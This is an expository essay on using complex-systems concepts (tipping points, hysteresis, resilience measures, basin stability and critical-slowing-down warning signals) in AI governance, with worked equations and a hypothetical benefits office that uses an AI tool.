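# Robustness, Resilience and Early-Warning Signals in the Governance of AI and Other Socio-Technical Systems

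## Complex systems, tipping points and the task for AI governance

Governments and companies that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) often have to act before any harm is visible, while evidence of the danger is still thin. Complex-systems science, the study of how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts, may help them. Its researchers have worked out why a lake, an ice sheet or a market can look steady for years and then change quickly and lastingly, and they can sometimes find statistical signs of the change beforehand. It is still unclear how far their methods apply to people, organisations and AI.

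The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators as facing an "evidence dilemma". Regulating too early can lock in a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives an example from computer security. We can know that AI systems help with certain hacking tasks and still have no reliable estimate of how many more attacks an economy will suffer or how much worse they will be, and ordinary risk assessment needs both estimates.

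Societies tend to wait anyway. *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems* (Scheffer, Westley and Brock) describes how several mechanisms together delay effective regulation when a small part of society causes a problem and everyone shares the harm. The delay matters more with AI because the technology keeps advancing. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks.

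### Complex systems, socio-technical systems and AI governance

A complex system has "a large number of parts that interact in a non-simple way", according to Herbert Simon's definition, which Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) adopt in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*. Even someone who knows the parts cannot readily predict how the whole will behave. In city traffic, for example, a jam can form even when every car works and every driver is sensible. A mechanical watch also has many parts, but a watchmaker can take it apart and predict from them what the whole will do. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, calls systems like the watch complicated rather than complex.

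A socio-technical system is one whose behaviour depends on interactions between people, organisations and technology. In a hospital pharmacy, for example, whether a patient gets the right dose depends on the prescribing software, the pharmacist's workload and whether nurses feel free to query an order. Failures in such systems often stem from tight coupling between parts, organisational conditions and inadequate controls rather than a single faulty component, according to the research on high-risk industries summarised in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

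Governance is the process by which people form, apply, interpret and reform the rules, norms and strategies for an area of policy. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, 2025) takes this broad definition from the political scientist Michael McGinnis. AI governance is that process for the building and use of AI. It includes statutes, the safety policies of laboratories, and a school's rule on when pupils may use a chatbot for homework.

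### A tipping point in one equation

The rest of the basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from a model small enough to work through by hand:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, expressed as a single number, and a is an external condition that acts on it. The rate at which x changes is dx/dt, which is positive when x is rising. The terms x and −x³ are feedbacks because they make this rate depend on the current state. The term x is a reinforcing feedback, which pushes a state above zero further up and a state below zero further down. The term −x³ is a balancing feedback, which is weak near zero but stronger than the reinforcing term when x is above 1 or below −1.

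When a = 0, the right-hand side at x = 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so x rises. At x = 1.2 it is 1.2 − 1.728 = −0.528, so x falls. At x = 1 the terms cancel and x does not change, which makes 1 an equilibrium. It is stable because x returns to it after a small push in either direction. There is another stable equilibrium at −1. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable, since the slightest push sends x to 1 or −1. Every starting point above 0 therefore leads to 1, and every starting point below 0 leads to −1. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of the two stable equilibria.

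Now let a fall, so gradually that x always has time to settle. A condition that changes gradually and alters how stable a system is goes by the name of slow driver. Solving a + x − x³ = 0 at successive values of a gives these equilibria:

| a | Upper stable state | Edge of its basin (unstable) | Lower stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| −0.10 | 0.946 | 0.101 | −1.047 |
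| −0.20 | 0.879 | 0.209 | −1.088 |
| −0.30 | 0.786 | 0.339 | −1.125 |
| −0.38 | 0.630 | 0.523 | −1.153 |

As a falls from 0 to −0.30, the upper state drops by about a fifth, but the distance from that state down to the edge of its basin shrinks by more than half, from 1 to 0.45. This distance is the largest sudden knock the state can take. Anyone who watched only the level of x would see a mild decline and miss the larger loss of resilience. Recovery from small knocks also slows as a falls, and most generic warning signals are attempts to detect that slowing.

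The upper state disappears if a falls too far. At any equilibrium, a = x³ − x. For positive x, x³ − x is lowest where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero, at x = 1/√3, or about 0.577. Its value there is −2/(3√3), about −0.385. If a is lower than that, no positive equilibrium exists. The upper state and the edge of its basin have merged and disappeared, and only the lower state, near −1.15, remains. This is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it into a different state. Mathematicians call this type a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. In *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a review of tipping in the Earth system, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to the same equation and find the same threshold.

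The fall starts slowly. With a at −0.40, x declines at only 0.015 per unit of time when it is at 0.577, but about fifty times faster by the time it reaches −0.577. Acting during the slow part can still reverse the fall, because x returns to the upper state if a goes back up to −0.30 while x is above 0.339.

After x has settled near −1.15, the same correction does not return it to the upper state, because the lower state is stable at a = −0.30 and even at a = 0. The lower state vanishes only when a rises past +0.385, and x then jumps to about 1.15. This difference between the path out and the path back is called hysteresis. Reversing a fall that happened at a = −0.385 takes a rise in a of 0.77, so a regulator who only restored the conditions of the week before the collapse would not reverse it.

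### What the symbols could mean for people

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI tool to recommend decisions and expects its caseworkers to check them. Let x measure how thoroughly they check, on a scale where 1 is careful review and −1 is approval by habit. Let a stand for the conditions that favour checking, such as the time available for each case. The reinforcing term x represents imitation and practice, since people check when their colleagues do and stay good at checking by doing it. The balancing term −x³ represents limits at both extremes, such as the number of hours in a day, which limits how much staff can check, and complaints, which lead someone to look at a file even when approval is habitual. A unit of time might be a month. If caseloads rise slowly for two years, checking declines a little and then collapses. Restoring the original time per case does not bring checking back,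 because staff have lost the habit and the skill.

Whether a real office would behave like this depends mainly on how strongly people imitate each other. Two theoretical papers support the possibility. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) reviews models from the physics of magnets in which imitation produces several equilibria and hysteresis, and applies them to the sudden loss of trust after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (2014) models trust and the network of relationships as evolving together, and finds that more than one equilibrium is possible for some settings. The models in both papers are deliberately simple, and the 2012 review itself calls such scenarios "enticing metaphors". They show that collective trust could tip under the assumed conditions, but not that it did.

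A system can have a sharp line between recovery and collapse without having a tipping point. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models how public trust in government AI and public controversy about it affect each other. The equations are linear, so the system has no second stable state to fall into. A disturbance dies out if a number calculated from the strengths of the links between trust and controversy is below one, and otherwise it generally grows. A lasting change in structure, such as memories of past controversies fading more slowly, can move the system across that line, but a scandal cannot. Lai and colleagues state that this is not irreversible tipping, and the model's parameters still need to be estimated from real data. Consistent with the table above, the level of trust is a poor guide to the margin of stability, because a system with high trust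 can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable.

The cubic equation is usually defended on the mathematical ground that a whole class of more complicated systems shares its critical behaviour. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (Klose, Karle and colleagues, 2019) makes this point and uses the equation to represent ocean circulation, the Greenland ice sheet and algae in shallow lakes. This defence assumes that a threshold exists, but nobody knows whether the benefits office has two stable states.

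The equation also omits random shocks, which can knock x out of its basin while a stays constant. It assumes that a changes slowly, although *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) includes cases where the speed of a change is enough to cause tipping. It represents an organisation as one number, so it cannot show one office's decline causing another's. It also treats a as independent of people's behaviour, although people respond to rules. Paz expects firms to split up or rebrand an AI system so that it falls outside a regulated category, with little reduction in harm. Paz offers no measurements of how often this happens, but if it does, a regulator who tries to raise a may end up with a different value than intended.

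The largest omission is that people governing a real system do not know its equation. In *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026), a neural network learned this same equation from simulated runs with 51 starting points and 51 settings of a, and then steered x to within 2 per cent of its target every time, despite added noise. No one can collect comparable data on a ministry or a market, because neither can be rerun from different starting points.

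### AI and its surroundings as a complex system

Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, apply the idea of a complex system to AI models, their training and the settings in which people use them. They begin with the growth in computing power used to train AI models, which rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. As such inputs increase, the standard measure of training error falls along a smooth curve, but particular abilities are much harder to forecast. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was larger than earlier models but had much the same structure, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several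 years.

Those scores are now out of date, but they still illustrate a forecasting problem, because someone who knew all the inputs could not have predicted which abilities would follow. Kolt and colleagues also draw a looser comparison with water freezing at a certain temperature. A model that gains an ability has not lost a stable state, and rapid growth in an input is not a sign of a threshold, since compound interest also produces rapid growth without one.

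Their examples of feedback are more concrete. Algorithms that predict house prices can influence those prices, which then feed into the next predictions. Recommendation systems respond to people's choices and so strengthen the preferences behind them. Text from today's models ends up in the training data of later ones, where errors and biases can build up over generations. Developers also increasingly use AI models to evaluate the safety of other AI models. All of these resemble the term x in the equation. Their strength relative to the balancing feedbacks has to be measured, and Kolt and colleagues say only that training on AI-generated data can degrade models "in some circumstances".

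A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one part causes others to fail, as when a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues see a similar risk in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products are built. A minor defect in one of them can appear in all those products, and an attack that works on one may work on others. This is a common cause rather than a cascade, because no product brings down the next, but it still invalidates any risk assessment that treats the failures as independent. A true cascade could occur if AI systems controlled the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI runs. Commercial pressure can also lead companies to put AI into high-stakes uses without sufficient safeguards.

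This is a good argument that AI and its surroundings form a complex system in Simon's sense, but it does not provide the tipping point or the measured x that a warning signal needs. The recommendations from Kolt and colleagues, beginning with early intervention, do not require a tipping point because they rest on how quickly harm can spread while a regulator waits.

### Three questions for any warning

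In the equation, the failure can have a precursor if a falls slowly, because the margin shrinks long before the upper state disappears. If a single large shock carries x over the edge while a is steady, there may be no warning sign for monitoring to detect.

An early-warning signal is a generic statistical sign that a system is losing resilience, such as a growing tendency for each measurement to resemble the one before it. Detecting one in real data requires a long, regular record of the right quantity. The benefits office probably records how many cases it closes, but not how carefully anyone read them.

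A warning is useful only if the lead time, the time between the warning and the failure it concerns, is long enough for people to believe the warning, agree on a response and carry it out. At least one of them must also have the power to change a. Because of hysteresis, a late response must be larger than an early one. Just before the threshold, a small rise in a keeps the system in its upper state, but once x has settled in the lower state, a must rise to at least 0.77 to bring it back.

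## What stability, robustness and resilience each measure

In the cubic equation, the distance from the upper state to the edge of its basin was the largest sudden disturbance that state could withstand. Many researchers would call that distance the system's resilience, but others use the word differently. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, report as many as 70 definitions. Most concern speed of recovery, the size of disturbance a system can absorb, the ability to adapt to unfamiliar events, or some mix of these. Biologists also often say "stability" when they mean speed of recovery, and some engineers say "resilience" when they mean robustness. These differences matter because a system can score well on one measure and badly on another, and because the measures need different data.

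### Fast recovery and large shocks

Take two invented systems, A and B. Each has a normal state at x = 0, and every shock pushes x upwards.

A: dx/dt = −2x(1 − x/0.2)

B: dx/dt = −0.5x(1 − x/2)

When x is very small, the bracket in each equation is close to 1. A small disturbance to A then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), so A's recovery rate is 2, while B's is 0.5. The disturbance halves in about 0.35 units of time in A and about 1.4 in B. Engineering resilience usually means this recovery rate, so A is four times as resilient as B in that sense.

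The bracket changes sign at x = 0.2 in A and at x = 2 in B. Above that point x grows without limit, which represents collapse. A shock of 0.5 pushes A past its threshold, where dx/dt is +1.5, and A collapses. The same shock leaves B well inside its basin, where dx/dt is about −0.19, and B returns to normal. Choosing between the two by recovery rate would have favoured A, the system that collapses.

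The ecologist C. S. Holling made the distinction between stability and resilience famous. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), he used "stability" for how quickly and smoothly a system returns to equilibrium, and "resilience" for its ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships between its populations. He later renamed these properties engineering resilience and ecological resilience. He thought ecologists had concentrated on behaviour near equilibrium largely because the mathematics is easier there.

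Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests. It is very rare except during outbreaks, and there had been six of those since the early 1700s. When several unusually dry years coincide with plenty of mature fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators can contain it and kills much of the fir. Spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out, can then grow, and young fir grows back among them. The budworm's numbers swing enormously, so the system has little stability in Holling's sense, but the swings help to keep all of these species in the forest. In some Great Lakes fisheries, by contrast, catches stayed high for a long time and then fell abruptly, and the stocks did not return to their old levels when fishing eased. Holling suspected that managing a fishery for a steady maximum catch could reduce its resilience while making its numbers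 look more dependable.

Researchers can measure a recovery rate from a record of how the system returns after small disturbances, or infer it from the system's ordinary fluctuations. The rate can warn of a failure that approaches through weakening recovery, but it does not show how far away the edge is. The edge is much harder to measure. Holling proposed measuring the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim, but conceded that we would seldom know enough about a system to do it. With that knowledge, one could say which single shocks would cause a collapse. In the earlier benefits office example, managers could find out how quickly careful checking returns after a busy week, if they measured checking at all. They could not find out directly how busy a week would end careful checking for good without letting it happen.

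### The share of shocks from which a system returns

Most real systems have many variables, so they can be pushed in many directions, and the basin may be wide in one direction and narrow in another. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) therefore searches for the weakest push that can switch the system into an undesired regime. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, instead proposed basin stability, the probability that a system returns to a given state after a random shock.

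The calculation needs a computer model and a stated distribution of shocks. The researcher draws, say, 500 shocked starting points at random, runs the model from each until it is clear where it will settle, and divides the number of runs that return by 500. If the true share is S and the number of runs is N, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N), which is at most about 0.022 for 500 runs. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, note that this error does not depend on how many variables the model has, which makes the method practical for large systems.

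If shocks to A and B are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, basin stability is 20 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. If shocks are spread evenly between 0 and 4, it is 5 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. If no shock reaches 0.2, it is 100 per cent for both. A basin stability figure therefore means little without the distribution of shocks used to calculate it.

Menck and colleagues also show that basin stability can fall while the recovery rate stays the same. They use a simple model of the Amazon, where trees help produce the rain they need by returning water to the air. Let C be the share of land under forest. Above a critical level of cover, dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − dC, where r is the growth rate and d is the death rate. Below that level, the growth term disappears and the forest dies. The forested equilibrium is C = 1 − d/r, and its recovery rate is r − d. With r = 1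 and d = 0.2, forest covers 80 per cent of the land and recovers at a rate of 0.8.

Suppose a drier climate raises the critical level from 20 to 70 per cent. The largest sudden loss the forest can survive drops from 60 percentage points to 10. If a shock is equally likely to leave any level of cover from 0 to 100 per cent, basin stability drops from 80 to 30 per cent. Forest cover stays at 80 per cent and the recovery rate stays at 0.8, because neither formula includes the critical level, so monitoring either measure would give no warning. The model is deliberately crude, with growth stopping abruptly at the critical level, so it is evidence that such a case is possible, not that the real Amazon is one.

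A system may also return too late to be useful. If a shock pushes B to 1.9, B recovers but takes about 12 units of time to come back within 0.1 of normal. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) extends the measure so that it can account for return time and what happens on the way back. If we count only returns to within 0.1 of normal in 5 units of time, B's score for shocks between 0 and 1 falls from 100 to 78 per cent.

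Estimating basin stability requires a model that is still accurate in conditions the real system may never have experienced. Researchers have applied basin stability to models of power grids, but nobody has a comparable model of a ministry. Even with an exact model, the estimates can be unreliable. In an example where the basins interleave at every scale, Schultz and colleagues found that estimates varied by up to 50 per cent with the numerical precision of the computation. Where a good model exists, basin stability is useful for comparing designs and for estimating the chance that a system will not recover from a large random shock, though it does not predict when the shock will come.

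Basin stability is also the wrong measure when somebody chooses the disturbance. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) applies ideas about resilience to science as a social institution, and adds to the usual models a strategic adversary who decides where to apply pressure, for example by manufacturing doubt. If a system can recover from 99 out of 100 equally likely disturbances, its basin stability is 99 per cent, but a well-informed attacker will use the hundredth. For deliberate attacks, the weakest disturbance that prevents recovery is a better guide than the average over all disturbances.

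### Performance within stated limits

A system can return to its normal state and still fail at its job in the meantime. Robustness concerns whether it keeps doing that job. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call a property of a given system robust if a specified set of disturbances leaves it unchanged. Hardly anything stays strictly unchanged under disturbance, so *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) requires only that the property be insensitive to the disturbances, by a stated measure. On this view, the question "Are bacteria robust?" has no answer until someone specifies the system, the property and the disturbances.

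Robust control, a branch of engineering, works in this way. The engineer sets limits on the uncertainty in advance, and then designs the system so that it meets a stated requirement everywhere within them. Suppose the requirement for A and B is that x must be below 0.05 one unit of time after any push of up to 0.1. After the largest such push, A is at 0.024 and passes, while B is at 0.062 and fails. The ranking has reversed again:

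| Measure | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate after a small push | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Size of push that causes collapse | 0.2 | 2 | B |
| Basin stability, shocks spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 20% | 100% | B |
| Value of x one unit of time after a push of 0.1 (must be below 0.05) | 0.024 | 0.062 | A |

Measuring robustness requires a list of disturbances with limits on their size, and a model or test to check performance against them. For example, one study in the collection introduced by *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks* optimised a grid of wind power plants to reduce losses from uncertain wind and from targeted attacks on the plants' communications. Robustness is the measure the benefits office could use most easily. Managers could slip files with known errors into the queue in both quiet and busy weeks, and count how many the caseworkers catch.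 They would not need a theory of tipping points, and they could find a weakness before it harmed a claimant.

Such tests can only reveal failures of a kind that somebody thought to include. Alderson and Doyle give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a backup flight computer in case the main one failed. On the first flight, the same software error crashed the backup and, moments later, the main computer. A duplicate computer protects against a fault in one machine, but not against an error in software that both machines run.

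### Highly optimised tolerance

Protection against expected disturbances can also make unexpected ones worse. Carlson and Doyle demonstrated this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if that square holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree after a spark.

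If trees are scattered at random, denser planting raises the yield only up to a point. Beyond that point, most trees are connected, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle's program added trees one at a time, each time choosing the position that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9. The resulting forest was dense, with lines of empty squares as firebreaks, which were closer together where sparks were more common.

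That forest has weaknesses that a random one lacks. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, they reach the large unbroken stands that were assumed to be safe. Where sparks land makes no difference to the random forest, because its trees were never arranged around them.

A smaller example shows the size of this trade-off. Suppose a forest of 120 trees has enough firebreaks for eight separate blocks, and 90 per cent of sparks land in its western half. Eight blocks of 15 trees would lose 15 trees per fire. The best arrangement is six blocks of 10 in the west and two blocks of 30 in the east, which loses an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 trees. If the pattern of sparks then reverses, the average loss rises to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 trees, while equal blocks would still lose 15. Fitting the blocks to the expected pattern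 therefore saves 3 trees per fire if the pattern holds, but loses 13 more if it reverses. A benefits office that moved all its checking to the kinds of case where its AI tool had erred before would take a similar risk.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system, but they see the same combination of high performance and unexpected fragility in power grids, computer networks and living things. Their remedy is to accept a yield below the peak in return for tolerance of design flaws or several sparks at once. They also suggest that such systems can be recognised because small rearrangements or changes in outside conditions alter their behaviour radically. A tester therefore has to go outside the conditions that the designers assumed to find this kind of fragility, since a long record of good performance under those conditions would not reveal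 it.

### Stretching and reorganising

Sooner or later, a system will face a disturbance that nobody listed. It then needs adaptive capacity, the ability to change its rules, structure or behaviour. David Woods, who studies safety in high-risk work, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to extend its capacity to respond when a surprise exceeds what it was prepared for. The ecologist Brian Walker and co-authors use "transformability" for the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when the existing one becomes untenable. These abilities differ from the resilience of A and B, whose equations never change.

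Adaptive capacity has no standard numerical measure. Evidence for it has to come from how people handled past surprises, from exercises, and from facts such as how many trained staff are free and who may suspend a rule. In the benefits office, a useful exercise would be to switch off the AI tool for a day without notice. The results might show that an organisation is running out of capacity to respond, but not which event will exhaust it. Holling thought this kind of preparation suited our ignorance of the future because it does not require precise predictions.

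Adaptation can also use up the capacity it depends on. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a society of 400 members who must produce enough energy to live on. Random shocks reduce the resource they harvest. Whenever energy per head falls below a minimum, one labourer becomes an administrator, who stops producing but makes the connected labourers more productive. The early appointments raise output greatly. Later ones reduce it, because each still removes a producer but there are few labourers left to help. The fall in output prompts more appointments, until everyone is an administrator and production stops.

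The model's outcome depends on a rule that administrators never return to being labourers. When Schunck and colleagues let members occasionally change roles at random, the society could escape collapse, as it could when labour was productive enough. They acknowledge that evidence on how the complexity of real societies changes is scarce. The model therefore gives a reason to examine the burden each response creates as well as whether it worked, but it does not establish that bureaucracies destroy societies.

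### Resilience of what, to what and for whom

Holling used resilience as a descriptive term, but it has since become a goal. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* gives *Brittle Power* as a key example. In that book, Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling's ecology. The mathematics does not support this change of meaning, because a basin of attraction can surround a bad state as easily as a good one.

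Holling noted that the insects that eat crops are highly resilient and that people have found them extremely difficult to eradicate. Menck and colleagues mention research that treats some cancers as stable states of a cell's gene network. They also observe that neurons must fire in synchrony for the brain to communicate and remember, but that synchrony accompanies Parkinson's tremor too.

In the model of the benefits office, approval by habit, the bad state, is already more resilient than careful checking well before careful checking collapses. With a at −0.30, careful checking recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 0.85 and withstands a push of up to 0.45, while approval by habit recovers at a rate of 2.8 and withstands a push of up to 1.46. A manager who wanted to restore careful checking would have to overcome that resilience, and a programme to make the office "more resilient"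 without saying in what respect could entrench the habit.

People may also have reasons to defend a bad state. Sobkowicz argues that once a research project has funding, the researcher, the university and the funding agency all benefit from recording it as a success, so almost every project succeeds on paper. The evidence for "almost every" is weak, since it comes partly from Sobkowicz's own enquiries to agencies, which said they had no failures or no such figures. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would make the reporting system resilient without helping the people who rely on the research.

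Anyone who calls a society resilient therefore has to state which property and which disturbance they mean, and whose interests the property represents. Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 wrongly refused claims and its caseworkers catch 95 per cent of the errors, in busy weeks as well as quiet ones. If 900 of the claims are in the office's main language and caseworkers catch 98 per cent of those errors, they catch only 68 of the 100 errors in the remaining claims. The office's average is robust to surges in caseload, but about a third of the wrongly refused claimants in the smaller group go without their money.

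## Critical slowing down and how it is calculated

The recovery rate is more practical to use than the other measures of resilience because researchers can estimate it from a system's ordinary fluctuations. As a system approaches certain tipping points, its recovery rate falls towards zero, which is called critical slowing down. This slowing produces the two most common early-warning signals, rising autocorrelation and rising variance.

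The ecologist Marten Scheffer and co-authors founded the field with their 2009 review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. Dakos's doctoral thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011), includes a version of it as a chapter. Scheffer and co-authors argued that systems as different as fisheries and the climate can show the same signs, because near a threshold their behaviour depends little on the details of each system. They considered the theory strong, but expected the signs to be hard to detect in real data.

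### From slower recovery to a statistical signal

The cubic equation used earlier, dx/dt = a + x − x³, is enough to derive both signals. Let m be the upper equilibrium and y the deviation from it, so that x = m + y. Substituting this into the equation gives a + m − m³, which is zero at an equilibrium, plus y − 3m²y, plus terms in y² and y³. Those last terms are negligible when y is small, which leaves

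dy/dt = −ky, where k = 3m² − 1

Here k is the recovery rate. At a = 0 the upper equilibrium is 1, so k is 2. At the tipping point m is 1/√3, so k is 0. Random shocks turn the equation into

dy = −ky dt + s dW

where dW stands for shocks that are independent from one moment to the next, and s is their strength.

Suppose someone records y at regular intervals of length Δt. Between two records, recovery multiplies the old deviation by e^(−kΔt), and new shocks add a random amount that is unrelated to it. The correlation between each record and the next, the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore e^(−kΔt). The closer k is to zero, the more of a deviation remains at the next record, and the more successive records resemble each other.

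The variance is the average squared deviation. Shocks add s² to it per unit of time, while recovery removes 2k times its current value. These effects balance when the variance is s²/(2k), so the variance also grows as k falls. With records one unit of time apart, the cubic equation gives these values:

| a | Recovery rate k | Time for a deviation to halve | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
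| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² |
| −0.20 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.38 s² |
| −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 s² |
| −0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 2.6 s² |

Between a = 0 and a = −0.30, the autocorrelation triples and the variance more than doubles, so the indicators show a loss of resilience that is hard to see in the level of x. But much of their rise comes late. At a = −0.20, the system has covered more than half the distance to its tipping point at −0.385, and the autocorrelation is still only 0.27.

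The reason is that, near a fold, k shrinks in proportion to the square root of d, the distance from a to the tipping point. In this equation k is approximately 2.63√d, so when d falls to a quarter of its earlier value, k only halves.

These formulas hold only under certain assumptions. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list four in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, and note that users of the method often leave them unstated. A stable equilibrium must be losing its stability as conditions change slowly. The shocks must be simple and small. There must be enough good data to estimate the recovery rate. Finally, the system must be close enough to the tipping point for a simple equation to describe it, with conditions still moving in the same direction.

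The table's last row shows why the shocks must be small. With s = 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 at a = −0.38, but the edge of the basin is only 0.11 below the equilibrium. A system with shocks that strong would probably have left the basin before a reached −0.38, so nobody would observe an autocorrelation of 0.83. A system can also tip without slowing down first, and recovery can slow when no tipping point is near.

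The most direct way to detect slowing is to give the system a small push and time its return. Scheffer and co-authors noted that the push can be too small to risk tipping the system. Dakos compared indicators in three models of land turning to desert and found that only recovery time gave a dependable signal in all three. If the benefits office behaved like the cubic equation, with time measured in months, managers could send it a few extra cases for a week, then track how quickly careful checking returned. Half of the lost care would be back within about 11 days at a = 0, 25 days at a = −0.30 and nearly four months at a = −0.38. However, this method needs a clear disturbance and a known normal level, and many systems have neither, so most researchers rely on ordinary fluctuations instead.

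### The procedure

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the standard procedure and applied it to simulated data. In their model, grazing on a resource such as pasture slowly increases until the resource collapses at about step 970. Because they knew a tipping point was coming, they could check whether each indicator behaved as the theory predicts.

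The analyst first chooses a variable to measure. The choice matters because a system with many parts may recover slowly in some respects and quickly in others. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a signal appears only if the variable responds strongly to the pattern of change that is losing stability. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) describe a model of juveniles, adults and predators in which only the number of juveniles gave a signal, and even that signal disappeared when the same random shocks hit all three groups. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in systems with many dimensions the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point, even though the mechanism of tipping is the same. In the benefits office, the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch would be a better variable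 than the number of cases they close. It could still be the wrong one if care were collapsing first in a type of case that managers did not sample.

The measurements also have to be comparable over time. If people fill gaps in an old record with typical values, its early years show less variation than there really was, and the variance appears to rise as real measurements replace the filler. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), which concerns the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic, shows apparent warning signals arising in ocean salinity records as observational coverage improved.

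Records should be evenly spaced and close enough together to catch a deviation before it fades. With records five units apart instead of one, the autocorrelation in the cubic equation would be below 0.02 at both a = 0 and a = −0.30, so the signal would be invisible. Dakos and colleagues note in their 2012 guide that many sampling schemes deliberately space measurements out to avoid autocorrelation, but the method relies on that autocorrelation.

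The next step is to remove any trend or seasonal cycle, because either can make neighbouring values similar even in a system that recovers quickly. For the grazing data, Dakos and colleagues subtracted a smoothed curve, with a bandwidth of 10 per cent of the record's length, and analysed what remained. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the curve follows the data so closely that subtracting it removes the fluctuations along with the trend. In some of their tests with narrow bandwidths, the standard deviation fell as the collapse approached, when it should have risen.

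The analyst then calculates the indicators within a window of fixed length, moves the window forward by one data point and calculates them again. In the grazing example, each window held 485 points, half the time series. Longer windows give steadier estimates but fewer distinct ones, and they blur the change the analyst is looking for. Conditions need to stay roughly constant within each window because the formulas assume k is constant.

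Kendall's tau is the usual summary of whether an indicator is rising. It is the number of pairs of values that rise over time minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. If the autocorrelation in five successive windows is 0.14, 0.19, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.43, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Tau ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. In the grazing example, tau for autocorrelation was 0.944 after detrending.

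A high tau is weak evidence by itself. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so a few unusual values can push the indicator in the same direction across many windows. Analysts therefore compare the observed tau with those of surrogate series, which are artificial records with the general statistical character of the real one but no approaching tipping point. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 surrogates from a stationary linear model fitted to the detrended data. Hardly any matched the observed rise in autocorrelation (P ≤ 0.001). For standard deviation at the same settings, P was 0.073, above the conventional 0.05 threshold, even though the data came from a model that was certain to tip.

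The result also depends on how the analyst makes the surrogates, so a rise that looks significant against one set may not against another. Common alternatives are to shuffle the timing of the record's underlying waves while keeping their sizes, or to cut the record into blocks and rearrange them. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that the wave method may be unsuitable for records with gaps.

Finally, the analyst repeats the calculation with other settings. Dakos and colleagues varied the window from 25 to 75 per cent of the record, tried many degrees of smoothing, and found a significant rise in autocorrelation for every combination. This check matters most when the analyst already knows that a collapse happened. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that people can choose variables, filters and thresholds that give accurate signals of past tipping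 points but may fail on future ones. Fixing the settings before looking at the outcome would guard against this.

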